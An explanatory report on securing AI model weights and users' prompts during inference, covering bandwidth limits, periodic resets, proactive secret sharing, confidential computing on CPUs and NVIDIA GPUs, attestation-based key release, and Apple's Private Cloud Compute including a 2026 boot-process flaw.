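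Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls. Anthropic claims only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. At 100 Mbit/s, a 3 TB model would take almost three days to copy. The same list includes short-lived credentials, with hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, to limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic says that its security program as a whole is not designed to stop state attackers with novel techniques or insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights.

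The bandwidth limits were still in place in Anthropic's next risk report, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have important exceptions. The secrecy is reasonable because a published exception would help an attacker, but it means outsiders have to trust Anthropic about how strong the limits are.

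In 2025, Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by October 19, 2026 it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not concentrated on corresponding physical security. The public roadmap doesn't mention the bandwidth limits by name, but an isolated server would still need a limit on outgoing data because it has to send replies.

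The roadmap also describes a prototype that checks whether outputs in Anthropic's live service come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the aim is to protect the integrity of its outputs. Such a check might also make it harder to disguise stolen data as ordinary replies, which a limit on volume alone cannot prevent.

### Systems in which resets do work

Security researchers have good reasons to recommend frequent resets. Some of their designs give much stronger results than the arithmetic for weights would suggest, because they protect things that lose their value to an intruder when the intruder loses control of the system or the defender changes a secret.

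#### Self-cleansing servers

In self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT), several virtual servers take turns online. Each works for a short time, then goes offline and returns to a clean state, whether or not anyone has detected an intrusion. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, reduced each server's exposure time to under a minute. In their load tests, a web application's response time increased only slightly. They also applied the method to servers that look up internet addresses and servers that handle logins.

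Slides by Sood (2010) describe the goal of short-lived servers as limiting losses, whereas firewalls and similar tools try to prevent all intrusions. This goal suits a web server well because if an intruder defaces a page or installs malware, the next reset undoes the damage within a minute, and the intruder has to start again. Sood gives the length of the longest transaction as the limit on exposure time. Transactions are short for a web page but can be long for an AI system working on a complex task.

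Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) later used the same reasoning, describing servers that are online too briefly for attackers to complete an attack. In terms of the formula, the exposed part of a server's life must be shorter than the time a break-in takes. If the defender misses that target, a clean reset can still fully repair a defaced page, but it can't recover stolen data.

#### A game of hidden takeovers

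Resets also have drawbacks, so a defender has to decide how often they are worth doing. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this decision through a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource. Either player can take control at any time, but each move carries a penalty, and a player finds out who is in control only by moving. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, explains that the players' benefits depend on how long they hold the resource. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, key rotation and the rebuilding of virtual machines.

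Rebuilding a server more often can reduce the time an intruder controls it. In a simplified example, an intruder takes over the server once a day at a random moment, and the operator rebuilds it every L hours. The intruder stays in control for L/2 hours on average, or L/48 of the time. That is 50% with daily rebuilding and about 2% with hourly rebuilding.

Suppose also that each rebuild costs 80 seconds of service, or 0.022 hours, and that the operator considers an hour of lost service as bad as an hour of hostile control. The combined loss, as a share of the time, is

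L/48 + 0.022/L

and it is smallest when L is about one hour. The choice of values is arbitrary, but the trade-off is general. Frequent resets can also make an attacker give up. If a break-in costs the attacker more than half an hour of control is worth, hourly rebuilding makes the attack unprofitable.

This is close to the real situation for live prompts. A server in the running example handles about 10,000 prompts a day. If it deletes each prompt after answering, the once-a-day intruder sees about 200 of them with hourly rebuilding and 5,000 with daily rebuilding. But an intruder who can return ten minutes after every hourly rebuild sees about 8,300 a day, so the benefit of hourly rebuilding depends on how hard it is to get back in.

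The game's payoff doesn't suit the theft of weights, because a thief can keep the data copied during each period of control. Half an hour a day at 100 Mbit/s yields 22.5 GB, so the once-a-day intruder would have the full terabyte after 45 days, even though the operator controlled the server for 98% of that time.

#### Shares that expire

Proactive secret sharing addresses a thief who collects pieces over a long period, which is the same problem that weights present. Ordinary secret sharing splits a secret, such as a decryption key, into n shares held in different places. Any k shares can recover the secret, and fewer are useless. But an intruder who breaks into one place at a time can eventually collect k shares. *Proactive secret sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, proposed renewing the shares periodically without changing the secret, so that old shares can't be combined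 with new ones.

For example, suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x. Three servers each hold one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, which is its value at x = 0. To renew the shares, the servers add another line that passes through the origin, such as 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x, so the shares become 15, 23 and 31 while the secret is still 7.

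A thief who stole 10 from the first server before the renewal and 23 from the second afterwards would draw a line through the two points and get −3 instead of the secret. To recover the secret, the thief needs two shares from the same period. Real schemes use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret. The scheme also depends on the servers deleting their old shares.

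*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, by Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, traces this approach to a 1991 paper by Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung. Its security model includes reboots and assumes that an intruder cannot predict or reconstruct the random numbers a machine uses while it is clean. The details of renewal matter too. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents attacks on two methods of refreshing shares.

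Credentials are similar to these shares. A stolen one is useless once the service accepts only its replacement. An operator could also use proactive sharing for the key that decrypts the stored weights. A thief who had already copied the encrypted file would then need to steal enough shares of the key within a single period.

The decrypted weights have no such protection. They work without any service having to accept them, and refreshing the key doesn't change them. In principle, the weights could stay split into shares during inference too. Ostrovsky and Yung's paper included a form of secure multi-party computation, which computes on shares without reassembling the secret. The machines have to exchange messages to do this, and Baron and colleagues were still looking for ways to reduce that traffic. For a model with a trillion parameters, the messages would add to an already enormous calculation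 for every token. An ordinary inference server avoids this traffic by keeping the weights readable in its own memory, where an intruder can copy them piece by piece.

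## How does confidential computing protect weights and prompts during inference?

Confidential computing prevents whoever runs the machine from reading the weights, though the program that runs the model can still read them. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot obtain, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory. The server must prove that these protections are on before the model owner or a user sends it anything secret.

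### Encrypted memory in the processor

With AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor creates a new encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the machine's private memory and decrypts it as it is read back. The data is readable only inside the processor chip, so a hypervisor that copies the private memory gets ciphertext at best.

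*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that these keys sit in hardware slots the hypervisor cannot access and disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. After that, an administrator who saved a copy of the encrypted memory has no key to decrypt it.

Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from tampering with memory it cannot read. In a replay attack, the host replaces an encrypted page of memory with an older copy. For example, if a page records whether the serving program should log prompts, the host could save the page while logging is on and put it back after the program switches logging off. The hypervisor also normally decides which physical page each of a virtual machine's addresses maps to. In a remapping attack, the host maps an address to the wrong page, so the program reads data that belongs somewhere else.

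AMD's original SEV encrypted memory but did not stop the hypervisor from tampering with it. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and the address where the page belongs. The processor uses this table to block the hypervisor from writing to private pages. With TDX, a software module signed by Intel manages the private pages instead of the hypervisor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists replay, corruption and remapping as the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over plain SEV because it protects against tampering.

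The processor also hashes the virtual machine's software at launch and records this hash, called the launch measurement, in the attestation report. A certificate chain links the key that signs the report to AMD or Intel.

The launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains at the start. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the confidential server vendor Confidential AI, describes the problem this caused in the company's own product. One virtual machine runs many containers that start later, so two different containers on the same machine produce the same attestation. A key service that checked only the launch measurement would give either container the other's secrets, so the company had to establish a separate identity for each workload. An operator can avoid the problem by putting the complete serving program in the measured image.

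### The GPU's confidential mode

The weights are in GPU memory most of the time, and the processor's encryption doesn't cover that memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the processor. NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps most of the code closed, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

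When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware then agree on a shared secret. The host carries their messages but cannot work out the secret from them. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret, with separate keys for different channels and directions.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. To send it a block of weights, the driver encrypts the block and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the block from the buffer and decrypts it inside the chip. It returns results the same way. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends keep a counter that advances with every message. If the host resends an old message, decryption fails because the message no longer matches the receiver's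 counter.

#### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

The H100 protects code and data in the GPU's memory with access control rather than encryption. Gu and colleagues point out that code and data have to be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them. Normally, an administrator can read the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. Confidential mode blocks this access to the protected part of the memory and to most registers. It also stops programs that use the protected memory from writing outside it, except through copying hardware that encrypts whatever leaves.

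The researchers tested the register part of this barrier with a program that read the whole 16-megabyte register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 locations still returned other values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what these contain and why they have to stay visible.

Whether GPUs in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypt their memory depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU, and the card encrypts traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The B200, which large data centres use, has its memory in the same package as the processor cores, as the H100 does. Published descriptions leave it unclear whether the B200 encrypts that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but they don't list memory encryption among Blackwell's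 improvements. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but they don't include the memory in their list of boundaries that the hardware encrypts. Their study measured speed (a loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference) and did not test security. It is safer to assume that the B200, like the H100, relies on access control and the difficulty of tapping memory inside a sealed package.

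#### What remains visible to the host

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its GPU commands but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could see when the driver calls the GPU, and could alter pointers so that calls run out of order, run twice or don't run at all. The duration of a transfer also revealed something about its size. The researchers didn't recover weights or prompts this way, and they reported the problems to NVIDIA.

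The researchers could not fully examine the path that carries the weights and prompts because a closed-source part of NVIDIA's CUDA software controls it. They saw which encryption keys the software fetched, but not how it used them, and they rated the path's security as unknown. A model owner therefore has to trust NVIDIA to secure this path, even after every attestation check has passed.

#### Models that need several GPUs

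The trillion-parameter model in the running example needs 1 TB of GPU memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model would need 13 of them, more than the eight in a typical server. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, which gives an eight-GPU server 1,464 GB. The model fits there with room for the KV cache, but the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which they do over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

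Hopper can place eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves their NVLink traffic unencrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA chose this for speed. Blackwell encrypts NVLink. Its hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link directly, which would make the staging buffer unnecessary, but software support has lagged. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still relied on staging buffers, and that the first support for direct link encryption reached Linux in February 2026.

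The Vera Rubin generation extends the protected environment from one server to a rack. VentureBeat reported that the NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says on its product page that it is in full production. A developer could use it to serve a model too large for eight GPUs without sending readable data between servers. These descriptions come from the manufacturer, whereas the tests by Gu and colleagues covered a single H100.

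| | Hopper H100 | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted through a staging buffer | The same, with direct link encryption being introduced | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Most GPUs in one protected environment | 8 | 8 | 72 |

### How a server obtains the key to the weights

A new server starts with an encrypted copy of the weights and no key. In the short-lived design, the key management service relied on an operating system's kernel to identify the program asking for the key. With confidential computing, it can rely on evidence that the processor and GPU have signed. The steps below combine a procedure published by NVIDIA with the reference design in the whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.)

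1. An agent, which is a program in the server's measured image, contacts the key service. The service answers with a random number that it has never used before. Evidence containing this number has to be new, so an attacker cannot resend evidence that a healthy server produced last month.
2. The agent creates a temporary pair of encryption keys in protected memory. It asks the processor for a signed report that contains the launch measurement together with a hash of the random number and the public key.
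3. The agent asks the GPU for a signed report too. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture. The report contains 64 measurement records, which cover items such as firmware and settings.
4. A verification service traces both signatures back to the manufacturers and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates. It then compares the measurements with approved values. For the GPU, NVIDIA publishes these values for each version of its driver and firmware.
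5. If the results satisfy the model owner's policy, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the server's temporary public key. The host passes the message along but can't open it, because the private key exists only in the server's protected memory.
6. The agent opens the message, and the server decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine. The driver encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

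An attacker who alters the image fails at step 4, because the measurement changes. An attacker who forwards a genuine server's report passes step 4 but gains nothing at step 5, because the key service seals the key to the genuine server. NVIDIA's procedure adds a stage in which the agent receives a token and then exchanges it for the key.

The operator has to keep the approved list current. Suppose the operator finds a serious bug, builds a corrected image and forgets to remove the old measurement from the list. An attacker who controls a host can start the old image, which passes every check and receives the key, and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The 30-day approval limit in the short-lived design would stop the attack, but perhaps only weeks later.

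Where the key service runs matters just as much. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider, or an attacker with the model owner's administrator account, can get around its policy. The model owner can run the service on its own machines, but must then build it securely and validate attestation correctly. The service can also run inside a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this option, because the key then never leaves protected memory.

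Some confidential computing environments have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to run without interruption and hold its keys in encrypted memory. This makes it poorly suited to daily rebuilding. The whitepaper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. That suits an operator that seldom restarts its servers, but not one that rebuilds all of them every day.

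### How a user sends a prompt that the operator cannot read

Key release protects the model owner, but it does nothing for a user whose prompt passes through the operator's ordinary software first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish services that decrypt prompts before passing them to the protected environment from services that decrypt them only inside it. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted works in the second way:

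1. Software inside the protected environment creates a pair of encryption keys and never lets the private key out.
2. The hardware signs evidence about the environment, which ties the public key to the measured software.
3. The user's client program checks the result of the attestation. Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority, a separate service, to verify the evidence against the expected measurements. If the software is different, the client refuses to connect.
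4. The client encrypts the prompt with the public key, using a standard called Oblivious HTTP. The load balancer and the host see only ciphertext.
5. The inference server decrypts the prompt inside the environment and sends it to the GPU over the encrypted link.
6. The server encrypts the response before it leaves, and only the client can decrypt it.

To spread users' requests over many servers, the service can have each client encrypt to one particular server, or have the key service release a shared private key to every server that passes attestation. Sharing the key makes it easier to move requests between servers, but an intruder who steals it from one server could read intercepted prompts meant for the others.

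NVIDIA's architecture requires any component that can access readable weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. In Anthropic's arrangement, an API server handles prompts before the inference server does, so both would have to be inside. A prompt cache, a system that retrieves the user's documents or an abuse filter would also have to be inside, because any of them could expose the prompt if the operator ran it on an ordinary machine.

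The user also has to trust the client program, whose environment Cohere lists among the things that must work correctly. If the service supplies the app or web page, a dishonest operator could provide a version that skips step 3. A company that writes its own client, or has someone inspect it, gets more from attestation than a person typing into a website. Encryption hides only the content of the conversation, and Cohere acknowledges that an observer may still see when a request arrives, how large it is and which model it is for.

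### What should run inside the protected environment?

Attestation only identifies the software, so protection depends heavily on what the developer puts in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general program that loads any model it receives and runs it. The program should do nothing with weights or prompts that inference doesn't require. Its image should contain no secrets, because anyone who obtains the image could extract them. A general loader also needs fewer changes than a program written for one model, so there are fewer measurements to approve and retire.

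The program should communicate with the outside only through a narrow, predefined channel. The whitepaper advises starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This advice is hard for AI services to follow, because the software that runs large models depends on big libraries such as PyTorch.

The model owner and the users both have reason to check that the running program matches the source code they have read. With a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical program, so each party can build it and compare the result with the published one. If the build isn't reproducible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, or an independent organisation can build it. If only the model owner builds the program, users have to trust that the owner hasn't added hidden logging.

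An intruder in the build system can add malicious code before anyone measures it. The whitepaper cites a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference about an insecure setup for building software for SGX, an earlier Intel technology. The setup downloaded tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with infected versions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come from the components that every such system depends on. A processor might have a flaw in its isolation, a supplier might ship tampered hardware, or somebody might break an encryption method. Introduced risks come from how a developer combines the components. The developer might leave a debugging mode on, let too many people edit the key policy, or fail to encrypt part of the traffic.

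An AI developer can't repair a processor, so it has to install the manufacturer's patches quickly. For models that need SL5 protection, RAND recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in such components before attackers find them. The developer has more control over introduced risks and can reduce them with design reviews and staged attacks on its own system. Attestation helps little against many of these risks because the approved measurement reflects any mistakes already in the approved image.

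### An outsider inside the protected environment

Suppose the service accepts pictures, and the code that decodes them contains a bug. An outsider with an ordinary account uploads a malformed picture. The decoder writes past the end of its allotted memory, and instructions hidden in the picture start to run as part of the inference program. This example is hypothetical, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify data-parsing bugs as a way for an attacker to run code inside the protected environment.

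The outsider can now read everything the inference program reads. The memory controller decrypts data for any code running in the virtual machine, including his. The program has access to the GPU, so he can tell the GPU to copy the weights back, and the driver will decrypt them. He can also read other users' prompts as they arrive.

If an attacker exploits a bug to break into a running server, the launch measurement doesn't reveal the attack, because the processor computed the measurement before the break-in. A user's client can check the server an hour later, receive a valid report and send its prompt to the compromised machine. If the operator destroys the server, the replacement has the same bug and passes the same checks, so it also receives the decryption key.

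An attacker who gains access to data inside the protected memory can send it out through replies to his own account, as fast as he could from an ordinary server. He may be harder to catch, because the host's security tools can't read the protected memory. To detect him from the inside, an operator has to build monitoring into the image, which adds to the software everyone has to trust.

An insider at the model developer may not need to exploit a bug. If he can get reviewers to approve an image that copies prompts to an outside address, the hardware will measure it correctly and the key service will release the key. Publishing the source code and using reproducible builds gives other people a chance to notice the change, but only if somebody competent reads the code. An insider who can edit the key policy could instead add to it the measurement of a program he wrote himself.

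Customers can also ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers. The new model won't have the same weights, but it may acquire some of the original's abilities. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because customers get the answers through normal use of the service. End-to-end encryption may make the practice harder to detect, since an operator who can't read the prompts can't search them for suspicious patterns unless the search runs inside the protected environment.

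The operator can still shut down a confidential workload or refuse to start it. NVIDIA's guarantee covers basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the PCIe or memory connections, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the GPU's package to probe its memory, which would probably destroy the chip. Cohere likewise says its service doesn't fully eliminate the risks of invasive probing and hardware side channels.

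## Can an operator prove that its servers keep nothing, without confidential computing?

An inference server that deletes a prompt after answering it sends the same reply as one that saves a copy first, so a user who sees only the replies can't tell the two apart, however many requests they send. Encrypting the prompt on its way to the server doesn't solve this problem. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software has to do the deleting, and no cryptographic protocol can by itself force a server to delete a request it has read.

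The operator therefore has to prove deletion through evidence about its software. The user needs to know which program receives the prompt, that this program deletes it, and that the operator can't log in or add another program while it runs. The evidence has to come from something the operator can't rewrite. It also has to be tied to the key that encrypts the prompt, because otherwise the operator could present evidence from a server that deletes prompts and send the prompt to a different one.

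Secure boot, code signing and attestation can provide evidence that servers keep nothing, and none of them requires the hardware to hide memory from a hypervisor. Trusted computing is therefore enough, in principle, to prove erasure. Without it, users have only the operator's word that their data is erased.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, is the main example. It answers requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for a model on the device. The original version runs on servers with Apple's own chips, while a version for Google Cloud, described in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, adds confidential computing. The 2024 announcement, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements for the system:

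1. *Stateless computation.* The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
2. *Enforceable guarantees.* Technical measures enforce the promises, without relying on outside components such as load balancers.
3. *No privileged runtime access.* Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. *Non-targetability.* An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly.
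5. *Verifiable transparency.* Outside researchers can check the promises, and can check that the software in service is the software they inspected.

Stealth Cloud's promise to keep nothing corresponds to the first requirement. The other four are Apple's attempt to give users grounds for believing it.

### What happens to a prompt

Each PCC server contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that Apple also puts in its phones. When the server starts, it accepts only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server runs.

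This rule excludes just-in-time compilation, in which a program writes new machine code as it runs. Machine-learning software often uses this technique for speed, but it has long been a source of serious security flaws, according to *PCC*, a review that the security company Trail of Bits published in the week of Apple's announcement. Apple avoided it by writing new inference software in Swift, a language that is compiled in advance and prevents many memory errors. Trail of Bits expected the GPU code to be in Metal, which lacks protection against such errors.

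As with Cohere's service, the user's device encrypts each prompt only for servers that pass attestation, so the load balancers in front of them can't read the prompt. The device compares each server's measurements with a public list of software releases, and the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the decryption keys.

Once the server has decrypted the prompt, traces of it could remain in several places.

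| Where a trace could remain | When it should disappear | What removes it or keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| The inference program's data | When the server returns the response | The inference program |
| Memory that the program used | When the server next recycles its address spaces | The server's system software |
| The data volume on disk | At the next reboot | The Secure Enclave, which discards the encryption key |
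| Logs | They should never contain it | Logging software that lets only predefined fields leave |

An address space is the range of memory that one running program can use. The server periodically replaces the address spaces that handle user data, which clears out anything a bug has left behind.

The disk protection is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding and overwriting every trace. The Secure Enclave generates a random key for the data volume at every reboot and never saves it. If a faulty program writes a prompt to disk, the server's own software can read it until the next reboot, which makes it unreadable. Apple's announcement doesn't specify how often the servers reboot or recycle memory, so users can't work out how long data kept by mistake would stay readable.

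Apple also left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. In the short-lived design described earlier, an administrator could get a one-hour login with a colleague's approval. Apple rejects even that emergency access because it is hard to limit while someone is using it. For example, an administrator who backs up a failing server might accidentally copy users' data. Without these tools, Apple's engineers see less of what their system is doing. Trail of Bits suspected that the engineers would not be able to tell from the remaining metrics when users' requests had drifted away from the training data, which can make a model's answers worse.

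New features have made it less clear what "stateless" means. By July 2026, the contents page of Apple's PCC security guide, as captured by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, listed an agent for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state". This exception is reasonable because a conversation needs some memory of earlier turns. But a user then has to know what determines the bound, which is harder to check than a rule that everything is deleted after each reply.

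### Why an attacker can't choose a victim

Apple's threat model includes someone skilled enough to open a server and extract data while the server is processing it. Apple tries to make such an attack expensive but doesn't claim to make it impossible. It also tries to prevent the attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to the compromised machine, an approach it calls target diffusion.

A request reaches PCC through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the user's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's load balancer receives neither the address nor the user's name. The device attaches a single-use token to show that it is legitimate. Apple signs these tokens with blind signatures, which means it doesn't see what it is signing and can't recognise the token later. The load balancer picks a few available servers, and the device encrypts the request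 for those servers only.

For illustration, suppose there are 1,000 servers, each request is encrypted for 20 of them, and an attacker has compromised one. The compromised server can decrypt 2% of requests. If the 20 are chosen at random for each request, someone who sends 100 requests has an 87% chance of encrypting at least one for that server. The attacker would still have to receive the request, and wouldn't know who sent it unless the text identified them. Target diffusion makes it hard to spy on a particular person, but a frequent user may still send something to a compromised server.

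Dittmar and colleagues found a weakness in the tokens. Each device uses a long-lived token to obtain batches of single-use ones. A value stored with each single-use token lets anyone who also has the long-lived token confirm that the two belong together. Only the server that processes a request should receive both tokens and the value, so an outsider can't link them. A compromised server could use the link to learn which of the requests it receives come from the same device, but the blind signatures would still hide the user's identity.

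Apple planned a statistical check on the load balancer, in case an attacker controlled both it and a server. Trail of Bits thought such an attacker could probably fake the statistics, unless someone collected them from the network itself.

### What outsiders can check

Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public log from which no one can remove entries unnoticed. It also publishes the software itself, within 90 days of the log entry or when the related device updates come out, whichever is sooner. Users' devices won't send data to servers whose software isn't in the log.

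If Apple released a version that secretly stored prompts, devices might use it for weeks before researchers could examine it. The log couldn't prevent this, but it is a deterrent because the entry would remain and Apple couldn't later deny having run that version.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) introduced a Virtual Research Environment that runs PCC's server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, with small changes to the kernel and the boot process. Researchers can use it to compare releases with the log, modify the software and run demonstration models. Apple also released the source code of some components, including those that check attestations and filter logs.

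Ernst & Young also reviewed Apple management's assertion about the company's controls over the process that sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). Such an audit covers procedures that measurements of software can't reveal, but users have to trust the auditor.

In the most detailed outside study so far, Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the client software on Macs and an iPhone and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol. But they noted that Apple has released only part of the source code, and that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the published programs from it. Researchers therefore have to study the compiled programs, which Apple has stripped of the labels that would make them easier to follow.

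The researchers then altered tokens on their own devices to see what Apple's servers would accept:

- They used the same "single-use" token between two and five times before it stopped working.
- They combined tokens from two different Macs, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the tokens belong together.
- They blanked out the signature on a long-lived token, and the server still answered.

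Apple's published source code contains a check of that signature, but the check seems to be switched off in the live service. Reading the source code is not enough to know how the live servers behave, because a setting can turn off part of the code. None of this shows that a server kept a prompt.

The same study looked for signs that PCC remembers earlier requests. Answers to selected questions stayed the same between December 2025 and early March 2026, and nothing suggested that one request influenced the next. This is useful evidence that PCC doesn't learn from its users or mix up their data, but it can't rule out a hidden copy of the requests, since keeping one wouldn't change the answers.

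### CVE-2026-20685: a flaw in the boot process

Drinor, a researcher working with the security company Sentry, used the research environment to find a more serious problem. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server each time it starts. The program downloads bundles of software and unpacks them with full privileges, before the server's normal protections are running. It didn't check the file names inside a bundle, so a name could direct a file outside the intended folder, which is known as a path traversal.

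The attacker needs to be "in a privileged network position" and may then be able to obtain sensitive information, according to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). In Sentry's account, the attacker supplies the configuration that the server loads while starting. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, for an attacker who is on a neighbouring part of the network and needs no account on the server. The score is based on a high risk to confidentiality and no risk to the system's integrity. The integrity rating seems too low for a flaw that let someone write files with full privileges.

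Drinor demonstrated that he could write such files during startup and redirect telemetry, including data about inference, to a server he controlled. Sentry doesn't claim that he took real users' prompts. Apple awarded him $150,000, the most it offers for reaching user data from a privileged network position. (A remote attacker who manages to run arbitrary code with full permissions can earn up to $1 million.)

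Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by checking file paths properly, and the public record appeared on May 18, 2026. On July 31, Sentry promised a more detailed technical paper within weeks, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early October.

The faulty program was part of the software that Apple had signed and published, so comparing its measurement with the public log would not have exposed the flaw. But anyone who read Apple's published source code could see that a function that should have validated the downloaded bundles was empty. The research environment then allowed an outsider to test the consequences without attacking a live server.

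More frequent reboots would not have prevented the attack and might have made it easier. A reboot erases old prompts, but it also runs the setup program again, which gives an attacker in the right position another opportunity.

The fix depends on attestation. The public log is permanent, so Apple can't remove the flawed release from it and has to find another way to stop its servers from running that release and users' devices from accepting it. Outdated images pose the same problem in a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

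### Whose word the proof rests on

Trail of Bits praised Apple's design but objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Two years later, *OpenPcc* makes the same objection, calling the guarantees questionable because the operator also controls the root of trust, the hardware on which every later check depends. A dishonest Apple could in principle build a chip that reports it is running approved software while running something else, and researchers who study the published software wouldn't find this.

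Releasing more code can't meet this objection. Apple's October 2024 releases addressed Trail of Bits' worry that researchers would get too little material, although Apple didn't present them as a reply. They didn't change who holds the attestation keys. Users of confidential computing also have to trust a chip maker, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA usually don't run the service. The chip maker and the operator would therefore both have to be dishonest, or one would have to deceive the other.

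Apple makes it harder for its own employees to tamper with servers secretly. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, then seals the case and activates a switch that detects opening. At the data centre, several teams inspect the server again and compare records from separate sources, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. A server must pass this inspection before it receives the certificate that users' devices look for. One corrupt technician would have trouble getting past these checks, but they are much weaker evidence that the company as a whole has not tampered with the servers, because Apple organises the inspections.

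Trail of Bits also worried about Apple's GPUs, which had received less scrutiny as AI hardware than NVIDIA's. The LeftoverLocals vulnerability still affected Apple's M2 chip when the review came out. Trail of Bits thought target diffusion would help, since an attacker couldn't choose to share a machine with a particular victim. PCC's code signing should help more, because the attacker has to run their own program on the GPU.

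#### Memory and physical access

The announcement does not mention encrypting the memory in which a PCC server holds prompts and weights. The defenses it describes against physical attackers are the inspections and target diffusion. Apple's general platform documentation describes a region of device memory reserved for the Secure Enclave, which is encrypted and resists replay. This protects keys, but a language model runs outside that region. *Apple’s Private Cloud Compute vs. Confidential Computing* (2025), from the security vendor Edera, concludes that PCC processes data in the clear. This is an outside interpretation, but it is the safer assumption for anyone worried about a person with tools and access to the machine.

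Vendors disagree about whether PCC counts as confidential computing. Edera says it doesn't, while Millet and Lauverjat, in *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute*, say it does. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says only that the hardware controls on memory "often" include encryption, so a lack of encryption doesn't settle whether PCC qualifies.

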